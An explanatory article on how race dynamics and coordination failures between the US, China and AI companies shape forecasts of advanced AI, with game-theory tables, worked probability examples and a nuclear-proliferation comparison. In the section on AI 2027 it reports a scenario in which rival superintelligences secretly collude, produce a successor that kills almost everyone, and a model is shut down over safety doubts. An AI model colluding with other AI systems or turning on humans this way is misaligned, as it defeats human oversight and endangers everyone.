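# How international coordination failures affect forecasts of advanced AI and its governance

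## What are coordination failures and AI forecasts?

A coordination failure is an outcome that all the parties like less than another they could have reached by acting together. The usual example is two countries that arm against each other, spend a great deal and end up no safer. In artificial intelligence, the parties are a handful of companies and two governments, and the problem is mostly speed. Each might prefer that everyone develop AI more slowly and carefully but still go as fast as it can because it expects its rivals to, which would make the contest a race.

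The date a very capable AI system appears and the rules that govern it depend partly on whether anyone holds back. People who publish forecasts of that date often do not state what they assumed about this.

### The technology and the parties

Most forecasts concern systems that do not exist yet. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires less capability and is less clearly defined. The research organisation RAND's report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses the term for AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Frontier AI means the most capable systems that exist at a given time.

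Automated AI research means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce the next AI systems. It is one reason people expect a lead to matter so much. If AI does a company's research, a company that is slightly ahead could also progress faster. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on why other governments may fear an American lead, describes how this compounding could turn a small initial lead into a much larger one.

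Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. It comes from specialised chips in data centres, and the biggest data centres are hard to hide. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that an attempt at superintelligence with current methods would need the largest data centres, but that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could change this.

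The American government has treated AI as a contest. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on safety reporting by AI companies soon after taking office, and six months later the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". Arbel and Tokson (2026) recount this history in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, but they think the contest with China is not really a race and is not worth running. China is the other state with the means to compete, though as far as outsiders can tell, its government has not merged the country's AI projects into one national effort. The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, wrote in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it would probably have heard of such a merger by August.

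Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead among the American companies, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI competes with them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work and institutions can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk soon voiced support, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026). The paper identifies the obstacle to pacing as each firm's possible reasoning that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

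Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, follow some months behind. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that American critics of a moratorium point to that plan. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the Chinese gap at about four months on an index that combines many benchmarks. It suggested that the true gap was larger, because a four-month gap would imply a Chinese model about as good as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and it expressed doubt that one existed.

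At least two contests are under way at once, one among American companies and one between the United States and China, and they may not have the same structure. The US government could in principle order American companies to slow down, but no higher authority could order both governments to do so.

### Three games

Political scientists model such situations as small two-player games. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) describes three games in which cooperation would benefit both sides but does not happen automatically. The games differ only in how the players rank the four possible outcomes. In each table, country A picks a row and country B picks a column. The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first.

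In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects separately and offer each a better deal for informing on the other. Each does better by talking, whatever the other does, and both end up with longer sentences than if they had kept quiet. With AI development in place of the police cell, the ranking looks like this:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
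| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone. Trust does not help, since A would race even if it were certain that B would slow down. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) observes that such failures can arise even when everybody involved understands the problem. The argument for racing assumes that the two countries play only once. If they expect to face each other repeatedly, they can punish a betrayal later, which can make restraint stable.

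The stag hunt comes from a parable by Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag and eat well if all of them stay at their posts. If any one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, that hunter gets a smaller but more certain meal and the stag escapes.

| Stag hunt | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that A now prefers slowing down together to racing ahead alone, perhaps because it fears what a hurried superintelligence would do to the country that built it. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both countries slow down and one where both race, because each country wants to match what the other does. Both prefer slowing down together, but they can still end up racing. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains how this happens in a stag hunt. A hunter who says he doubts the others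 gives them reason to expect him to leave. That makes them more likely to leave, which in turn gives him good reason to leave.

The trust needed in a stag hunt depends on the sizes of the payoffs, not just their ranking. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 10, 2, 1 and 0 to each country, from best to worst, and that A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*. Slowing down is worth 10*p* to A, while racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should slow down whenever *p* is above one in nine. With values of 10, 8, 6 and 0 the ranking is the same, but *p* has to exceed three in four. A government could therefore accept a fairly unreliable inspection system with the first set of payoffs but not with the second.

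The game of Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road. The one who swerves loses face, and if neither swerves, they crash.

| Chicken | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Here the worst outcome for both countries is that both race. This would describe two governments that each think a joint race would almost certainly end in disaster, but would still rather the other one stopped. The equilibria are the two outcomes in which one country races and the other yields. Each side therefore has a motive to look as though it will never yield, and coordination fails when both do so convincingly and end up racing.

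*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, pairs each game with a safety problem: the prisoner's dilemma with capability races, chicken with brinkmanship, and the stag hunt with the adoption of safe practices. The first pairing is contested. Abraham and colleagues get a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from racing ahead exceeds the shared risk of a hurried AGI, and something like a stag hunt when it does not. Katzke and Futerman argue that the dangers are great enough to make the race a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. The disagreement is therefore partly about how dangerous the technology is. Terminology also varies. The RAND report uses "coordination game" only for the case resembling a stag hunt, but a prisoner's dilemma also ends in a coordination failure in the broad sense, because both sides could have done better together.

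Some races are not failures of this kind. Oye also describes deadlock, in which at least one side prefers mutual conflict to mutual cooperation. If the United States and China both preferred a joint race to a joint slowdown, say because they thought the dangers small and the benefits large, no treaty could make both better off by their own standards. Oye passes on a warning that scholars who see a conflict should check for deadlock before asking why the two sides missed a common interest. The warning applies to AI because outsiders can see the racing but have to guess at the preferences behind it.

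### The security dilemma

A state that wants only to be safe can still set off a race. The German scholar John Herz named this problem the "security dilemma" in 1950, and Jervis defines it by the fact that many of the ways a state tries to make itself more secure make others less secure. States seldom have options like window bars, which protect a householder without alarming the neighbors.

His main illustration is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. When Germany also began to build a powerful fleet, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, saw only a threat, reasoning that a superior German navy would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea could bring British troops closer to Berlin. Grey was right about the German fleet. But the Germans knew that in any quarrel Britain could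 seize their colonies and cut off their trade, so Britain's navy let it coerce Germany whether or not it intended to.

Jervis also quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If both Britain and Russia built one, the author expected the military advantages to cancel out and the money to be wasted. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off, so he favoured building. He did not list the possibility that neither country would build, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. A forecaster who never considers a joint slowdown in AI development makes the same omission.

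According to Jervis, the dilemma is less severe when defence has the advantage over attack and when other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. It is also less severe when a state can withstand being cheated. Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought their country was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead, while the programme's supporters thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. Both camps were estimating how badly the United States would fare if it slowed down while its rival raced, which is the lowest-ranked outcome in two of the three tables.

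Advanced AI does poorly on these tests. A system that finds software flaws for its owner to repair also finds flaws for its owner to attack, and a rival cannot easily tell which use the owner intends. *Demonstrating Restraint* lists what foreign governments might fear from an American monopoly on powerful AI, including devastating cyber-attacks and new weapons. The worst case, which the paper calls "trampling", is that the United States would use a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival. An American programme intended as protection could look to Beijing like preparation for trampling. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, but concedes that the overall effect of advanced AI on international relations is very hard to predict.

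### Four things called forecasts

People use the word "forecast" for statements that treat rivalry in different ways. An all-things-considered forecast averages over every possibility, including slowdowns and agreements, weighted by likelihood. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports on a survey that comes close to this. In April and May 2026, a panel of AI experts and practised forecasters estimated how large AI's impact will be in 2040, using the statistician Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies. Because the question had no conditions attached, the panellists had to allow for any treaties, bans or wars that might come first.

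A conditional forecast is a probability or date that applies only if a stated condition is met. An all-things-considered probability is the average of the conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each condition is. Suppose a forecaster gives fully automated AI research a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if no government slows AI down and a 20% chance if governments do, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. The all-things-considered probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. If the forecaster later decides a slowdown is 60% likely, it falls to 36%, even though the technology and both conditional probabilities are unchanged. If a slowdown does happen, the outcome cannot show whether 60% was a good estimate, because that estimate assumed no slowdown.

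Forecasters have mixed up the two kinds of forecast. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled which kind it was publishing. Its supplementary notes implied that the forecasts allowed for government slowdowns, while some of its members explicitly assumed there would be none. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* made the dates conditional on AI development going "as fast as is technically feasible". The update also gives "all-things-considered" views, which are the model's output after each author has adjusted it by judgement, for instance for shortages of training data. These views still exclude the chance of a deliberate slowdown.

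A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future. Some scenarios are purely illustrative. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, built a set of them by first listing 25 factors that could shape the path of AI, much as climate and energy planners do, and it offers the results as a range of possibilities to consider. Other scenarios are closer to predictions. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's best-known story, is presented as a "best guess" and centers on an arms race between the United States and China. Yet when a co-author asked in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* whether the team really expected things to move so fast, the answer was "Sort of no", because the lead author's median date had shifted during the writing. A best guess can still differ from the median, because arrival dates can run late by decades but early by only a few years, so the single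 most likely year may fall well before the median. A story with many details is also improbable as a whole, even when each step is the most likely next one.

A scenario can also recommend a course of action. The AI Futures Project published one such scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in 2026. Fudenberg and Koh cite the group's work as outlining how the United States and China might sustain cooperation on AI by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. Authors can recommend such a course while thinking it unlikely, so a reader who takes the scenario for a prediction may overestimate their confidence in diplomacy.

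All four kinds of statement therefore involve the same two governments and the same few companies. Some statements describe them as slowing down and others as racing, sometimes as an assumption and sometimes as an estimate. What happens to a forecast if the cooperation it assumes does not occur, or if cooperation it ruled out does?

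## What do AI forecasts assume about cooperation?

The best-known dates for advanced AI come from forecasters who assume that nobody will deliberately slow development. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project explained that it chose this assumption because it found it more informative to forecast development at full speed than to guess how likely various levels of slowdown were.

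### Dates that assume no slowdown

The August dates are for an "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Project leader Daniel Kokotajlo and two colleagues published separate forecasts.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
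| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three forecasts assume that nobody slows AI down, so expectations of a treaty don't explain their differences. Lifland's last date is forty years after Kokotajlo's because Lifland has more doubts about the technology and about the group's own model.

The forecast dates also change quickly. In April, the *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. A bigger change came in November, after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI had sped up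 progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

All the authors now think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

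That wording is looser than August's "as fast as is technically feasible". A financial crash that halved spending on data centres would arguably break the August condition, because AI would no longer be advancing as fast as it could. It would not break the November condition, because nobody would have slowed AI on purpose. A two-month pause at one company would break the August condition, but people could disagree about whether it was "substantial" enough to break the November one.

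The November dates come mostly from extending recent trends. One method extends the improvement in AI's "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, and gives July or September 2027. Another extends AI company staff's reports of how much AI speeds up their work, and gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when it is limited to simulated futures that match METR's estimate for November. The companies produced all these trends while competing with one another. Extending them assumes both that there will be no treaty and that the competition, along with the spending it brings, will continue.

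Critics of the November dates mostly dispute the assumptions about technology. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research and are no evidence that AI capable of this would soon outdo experts at everything else. Tadepalli also thinks AI helps researchers less than it appears to. OpenAI asked its researchers how much computing power or staff they would give up to keep the newest models, and Tadepalli calculates that their answers imply AI makes them about 1.3 times as fast. Tadepalli's earlier analysis of the Anthropic figures had used a factor of seven.

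Other forecasters give different numbers but attach a similar condition, that nobody slows AI development down. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz would be surprised if nobody did anything to slow down and nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, but writes that collective action by companies or governments would lengthen these timelines. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a one in three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's summary of that view includes the condition "absent any slowing down" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

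Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, although their forecast is conditional on no such coordination. If an agreement comes in time, no Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027, but this will not make the forecast wrong, because its condition will not have been met.

### A race, a slowdown and a plan

The same group's scenarios make more specific assumptions about China. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells one story with two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown".

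In the shared part of the story, the AI Futures Project imagines a leading American company, OpenBrain, in "twin arms races" against China and its American competitors, who are three to nine months behind. In mid-2026 the Chinese government begins to nationalise AI research and gather the best researchers around one company, DeepCent. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. In February 2027 its spies steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of OpenBrain's model Agent-2.

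In the race ending, OpenBrain continues developing AI. The United States and China both build up large stocks of advanced weapons with AI's help, and in 2029 they negotiate a peace treaty with AI advising both sides. The treaty is actually a bargain between the two countries' superintelligent systems. It produces a new system, Consensus-1, which serves neither country and kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Because the two countries reach the treaty only after superintelligence exists, it cannot delay superintelligence.

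In the slowdown ending, public pressure and doubts about the safety of OpenBrain's best model, Agent-4, lead an oversight committee to vote to slow development. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds more transparent models that may be less capable. China does not slow down in return, and DeepCent keeps trying to catch up. The US government uses the Defense Production Act to transfer weaker American companies' data centres to OpenBrain. Much later, the world's countries join a federal world government.

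China races in both endings. In the slowdown ending, the leading American company, OpenBrain, and its overseers decide to slow down without an agreement with China. They can do this because OpenBrain is ahead and the government adds to its resources. Neither ending shows the outcome that the stag hunt makes possible, in which both countries hold back before either has superintelligence.

The slowdown ending also depends on how far ahead OpenBrain is. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) instead puts two American rivals only one month behind OpenBrain, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead by early 2026. A company with a one-month lead that shut down its best model would probably fall behind, so its overseers would find the same vote much harder.

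*AI 2027* reached its race ending by repeatedly asking what would happen next. The slowdown ending came afterwards, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, and was harder to write because it had to steer towards a good result. *AI 2027* describes its overall aim as predictive accuracy, not recommendation, but the slowdown ending is weaker evidence about what will happen because its outcome was chosen in advance. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland defends the amount of detail because it gives readers specific hypotheses, even when a particular one is unlikely.

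*AI 2027* gained a note in November 2025 clarifying that its authors' median forecasts at publication, which ranged from 2028 to 2035, were later than the year in the title.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 with the subtitle "Plan A", describes the case that *AI 2027* leaves out, in which the United States and China agree to slow down and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without decisive action by the two governments, it would have arrived in 2030. *AI 2040* calls for a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that with such a slowdown, development would take perhaps a decade instead of one year.

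The 2040 date is conditional on Plan A, or something like it, happening, which its authors consider unlikely. They put the chance at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

The ten-year delay applies only to superintelligence. In the scenario, governments let AI reach the level of top human experts and pause there in the mid-2030s. Such a deal would therefore delay expert-level AI less than it delays superintelligence. Only 8% of Americans have paid work by then, so forecasts of AI's effect on jobs might change less than the word "slowdown" suggests.

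The 2030 date is already in doubt. It predates the METR report, and if a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, superintelligence without a deal would probably come before 2030. This is a problem for the plan, in which an American president decides in 2028 or 2029 whether to seek a deal. On the November dates, AI could be doing the research that leads to superintelligence before the president decides.

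The two dates also leave out some possibilities in between. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. In his view, Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. That would be a slowdown without a treaty, at least at first. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested that the US government might instead take over the AI companies. The reader also objected that the plan assumes political leaders in 2028 will see AI as a race to superintelligence with China, when most politicians regard AI and China as separate issues.

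### What surveys leave to the respondent

Surveys of experts seldom specify whether rivals cooperate. AI Impacts, a research group, has run large surveys that asked machine-learning researchers to assume that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, and to estimate when machines would outperform humans at every task. A war would presumably count as such a disruption. It is less clear whether a treaty that limits training runs would, since people who welcome it would not call it negative. Two researchers with identical views about the technology could therefore give different dates because one allowed for a treaty and the other did not.

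The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which attached no conditions to its question about AI's impact in 2040, has also asked many narrower questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* summarises a round from November and December 2025 and lists no condition about treaties, pauses or rivalry. The median expert expected very large data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. A treaty that capped AI data centres would lower that figure, so each panellist's forecast assumes some likelihood of such a treaty, even if the panellist never considered one.

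This makes errors hard to interpret. Forecasters might give a late date because they doubt the technology or because they expect diplomacy to slow it down. Recent forecasts have missed because they underestimated technical progress. The same panel's median expert expected AI to solve 33% of the problems on a hard programming test by the end of 2030, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Given that record, a late median in a survey is poor evidence that the respondents expect governments or companies to show restraint.

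### Adding the chance of a deal

Someone who accepts a no-slowdown forecast still has to allow for the possibility of a deal. Suppose that without a slowdown, superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and an 80% chance by the end of 2035. Suppose also that a deal would rule out superintelligence before 2040 and has probability *q*, which is between 5% and 20%. That range is what *AI 2040* estimates for Plan A, and the other numbers are invented. The probability of superintelligence by any date before 2040 is then (1 − *q*) times the no-slowdown probability.

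| | No chance of a deal | *q* = 5% | *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence by the end of 2030 | 50% | 47.5% | 40% |
| Superintelligence by the end of 2035 | 80% | 76% | 64% |
| Median date | end of 2030 | mid-2031 | early 2033 |

The last row assumes that the no-slowdown probability rises by six percentage points a year between 2030 and 2035. The median is the date at which the total probability reaches 50%. With a 20% chance of a deal, that happens when the no-slowdown probability reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. Rising from 50% to 62.5% takes a little over two years.

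A deal would delay superintelligence by many years if it happened, but the possibility of a deal moves the median by only about two years, or about five months when *q* is 5%. The median doesn't depend on how long the delay is, so it would still be early 2033 even if the deal ruled out superintelligence until 2100.

The later part of the forecast changes much more. Without any chance of a deal, the total probability reaches 80% at the end of 2035. With a 20% chance, it cannot reach 80% before 2040 unless superintelligence would be certain by then without a deal. A 5% chance of a deal makes almost no difference to the date by which superintelligence will probably exist, but a 20% chance matters to somebody planning a pension system or a power grid for 2045, because it accounts for much of the probability that superintelligence will still be years away.

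The median also shifts unevenly as the chance of a deal, *q*, rises. At *q* = 37.5%, the median reaches the end of 2035. Above 50%, it cannot fall before 2040, however fast the technology advances. Two people who hardly disagree about the chance of a deal, putting it at 45% and 55%, may therefore report very different medians. The shift also depends on how concentrated the no-slowdown forecast is. If most of its probability falls within a year or two, as in some of the November forecasts, a 20% chance of a deal moves the median by only months.

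The example allows only two outcomes, either a deal that holds until 2040 or no slowdown. A weaker deal, or one that collapsed in 2034, would fall between them.

### Fast progress changes the chance of a deal

The calculation above multiplies the chance of no deal by a forecast of the technology, which assumes the two are unrelated. They are probably related, but it is hard to know in which direction. Fast progress leaves diplomats less time, and a ban would come too late once superintelligence exists. But fast progress may also frighten governments into acting.

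Suppose, again with invented numbers, that progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Superintelligence arrives by the end of 2030 if progress is fast and there is no deal, but not otherwise. The overall chance of a deal is 20% in every row of the table.

| How speed affects diplomacy | Chance of a deal if progress is fast | Chance of a deal if progress is slow | Superintelligence by the end of 2030 |
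|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Fast progress leaves too little time | 5% | 35% | 47.5% |
| Fast progress alarms governments | 35% | 5% | 32.5% |

The same 50% forecast and 20% chance of a deal can thus produce totals from 32.5% to 47.5%. The last two rows differ by more than the deal's entire effect in the first row.

The events of November 2026 support both stories. METR's estimate raised alarm, at least among people who were already worried, and led Lifland and colleagues to call for an urgent pause. It also moved their forecast dates to before the presidential decision in their own plan.

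Simple multiplication would be correct if the 50% were the chance of superintelligence among the futures in which no deal happens. But a forecaster who models the technology and leaves out slowdowns is estimating what would happen if nobody slowed down in any future. In the last row of the table, deals mostly remove the futures with fast progress. Only about 41% of the remaining futures have superintelligence by the end of 2030 (32.5 divided by 80), even though the forecaster's 50% is correct for a world in which nobody slows down. The phrase "conditional on no slowdown" can mean either number, and forecasters rarely say which they mean. The wording "as fast as is technically feasible" suggests the 50%.

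### What a treaty would cause

A similar mistake is to treat the probability of an outcome given a treaty as the effect of the treaty. The circumstances that lead governments to sign a treaty can also affect that outcome.

In 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, brought together about 20 forecasters and subject experts for a two-day workshop. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030 by varying two factors. The first combined how suddenly AI takes off with whether one or many developers lead, and the second was whether companies and countries cooperate or compete.

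One group wrote a fictional history for the scenario in which a pause on AI development lasts. In it, terrorists use a language model in 2026 to blackmail politicians in five countries, mixing real secrets with fabricated recordings, and several politicians kill themselves. The scandal builds support for a pause. China is at least five years behind because export controls have left it short of chips, and only three company groups and the US government can build the most advanced models. The United States then proposes a treaty that bans very large training runs. China resists at first but signs to keep its access to chips.

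If a forecaster judged that AI disasters were rare in futures with such a treaty, comparing those futures with ones without a treaty would not show how much of the difference was due to the treaty itself. In this story, China was far behind and only four developers had to agree, which would have made a race less intense even without a treaty. The blackmail campaign had also led governments to take AI seriously.

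A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose governments are equally likely to be alarmed or complacent about AI. The chance of a treaty is 30% if they are alarmed and 10% if they are complacent. In both cases, a treaty lowers the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, from 20% to 10% if governments are alarmed and from 40% to 30% if they are complacent.

The risk averages 15% in futures with a treaty, because three quarters of them have alarmed governments, and about 31% in futures without one. The treaty itself accounts for only 10 points of this 16-point gap. The other six arise because alarmed governments are both more careful and more likely to sign. This comparison can also understate a treaty's effect. If governments sign only after AI has become very dangerous, the average risk may be as high in futures with a treaty as in those without one, even though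 the treaty helps.

The same caution applies to the workshop's numbers. Its report gives probabilities of 51% and 68% that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030, and attributes the difference to policies on AI hardware. This is correct if the participants imagined a government imposing the policies on an otherwise unchanged world. If they imagined the kind of world in which a government would choose such policies, other features of that world account for some of the 17-point difference. On average, only five or six people answered each question, so a median could have shifted noticeably if one or two of them had changed their answers. Metaculus itself warned against treating the figures as authoritative.

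According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A happens, and thinks it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on humans under current conditions. Treating the difference between these estimates as the benefit of the plan would be the same error, because Plan A would happen in a world where two rival governments had understood the danger and managed to work together closely. Such governments might have reduced the risk in other ways if the plan had failed.

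A forecaster can better estimate a policy's effect by changing one thing in a model and leaving the rest alone. The AI Futures Project moved toward this in August, when it began to simulate the leading company's training runs explicitly. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* notes that this would let the group predict what happens under policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development. Such a prediction depends on the model being right about the technology, but not on which governments would adopt the policy.

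### For and against conditional forecasts

The best reason to publish conditional forecasts is that they show what people disagree about. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. Erdil saw about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. They disagreed mainly about how fast the technology could advance. They agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty might be necessary. If each had given only a single all-things-considered date, readers would not have seen how much they agreed on.

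Conditional forecasts are also easier to test, as long as the condition holds. It seems to have held so far for the AI Futures Project's forecast, since METR found that AI development at Anthropic was speeding up. If that continues through 2027 and no Superhuman AI Researcher appears, the forecast will have done badly, and a treaty could not explain the failure. An all-things-considered forecast can be right by accident, since a panellist who wrongly expects both slow technology and no treaty may still name the correct year if the two errors offset each other.

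A vague condition makes a forecast harder to test, because forecasters who miss their date could call some delay a substantial slowdown. Several companies now publicly favour pacing, so small voluntary delays are quite possible, and the forecasters would have to decide afterwards which ones counted.

Readers also leave out the condition. Tadepalli's critique is careful about the evidence, but its opening paragraph summarizes the November forecast as "they predict superintelligence in 2027", which omits both the condition and the 35–65% range. Patel likewise writes that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year". Lifland and colleagues, who made the forecast, contributed to this by subtitling their November post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" and putting the assumption about slowdowns in brackets further down.

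Forgetting the condition matters more when a slowdown is more likely. If a slowdown has a 5% chance, a reader who forgets the condition overstates the probability for 2030 in the first worked example by 2.5 points, much less than the forecasters' own disagreements. If the chance is 40%, the error is 20 points. Readers therefore need an estimate of that chance, which the forecasters have left out, and most readers know less than the forecasters do about how likely governments and companies are to slow down.

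## How did earlier technology forecasts misjudge cooperation?

Forecasters of nuclear weapons, missiles and ozone-destroying chemicals also had to guess whether anyone would show restraint, and enough time has passed to check their forecasts. Some misjudged whether rivals would cooperate, some misjudged how strong a rival was, and some ignored how people would respond to the forecast itself.

### Kennedy's warning

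In March 1963, President Kennedy said that unless talks on a nuclear test ban succeeded, there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He said a president in the 1970s could face as many as 25. By the end of that decade there were about seven. China, Israel and India had joined the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, although Israel has never acknowledged its weapons and India had only tested a device. In 2020, *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues) counted nine nuclear powers.

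Kennedy's forecast was conditional ("unless we are successful"), and he was using it to argue for a test ban treaty that two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on a ban that August, but it allowed underground tests, and France and China did not join. It is therefore unclear whether his condition was met.

Kennedy's numbers resembled those in a memorandum that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had sent him a month earlier, "The Diffusion of Nuclear Weapons with and without a Test Ban Agreement". According to *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), McNamara named eight countries that might get the bomb within a decade and expected more to follow as the cost fell. He rated China's motivation to get it as high and West Germany's as moderate, but most of the others' as low or unclear. Kennedy left those ratings out when he spoke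 to the public.

Yusuf finds the same omission in many forecasts of the period, which assumed that countries able to build a bomb would decide to build one. In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research group, used measures of industry and technology to conclude that 12 countries could make plutonium weapons within five years. That same year, the British politician Denis Healey wrote that no country able to build the bomb had yet resisted doing so. This was true of the first few countries, but those countries had wanted the bomb most.

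Three months after Kennedy spoke, the CIA completed a better forecast, but it was secret. *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) also listed eight countries that could build nuclear weapons within ten years. Canada could test a device one or two years after deciding to, Sweden in two or three, and Japan in five or six. But the CIA believed that only China had started a weapons programme and that Israel would probably try. It expected no widespread proliferation, because political and military motives would matter more than wealth or skill. Only six of the eight names match McNamara's list, although Yusuf describes the estimate as a repeat of his. The CIA also thought most of its eight would abstain. Five did, while China, Israel and eventually India built weapons.

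India's 1974 nuclear test renewed alarm about proliferation. A year later, the CIA named ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear explosives, and suggested that the most realistic policy was to "delay and space out successive nuclear debuts". Two of the ten, Pakistan and South Africa, later built weapons, and South Africa has since dismantled its own.

### What held the number down

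The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the obvious explanation for the slow spread of nuclear weapons, but it came too late to explain much of the error in Kennedy's figure of ten nuclear powers by 1970. The treaty, in which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspections, opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. No country has built nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections, and only North Korea has withdrawn, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington.

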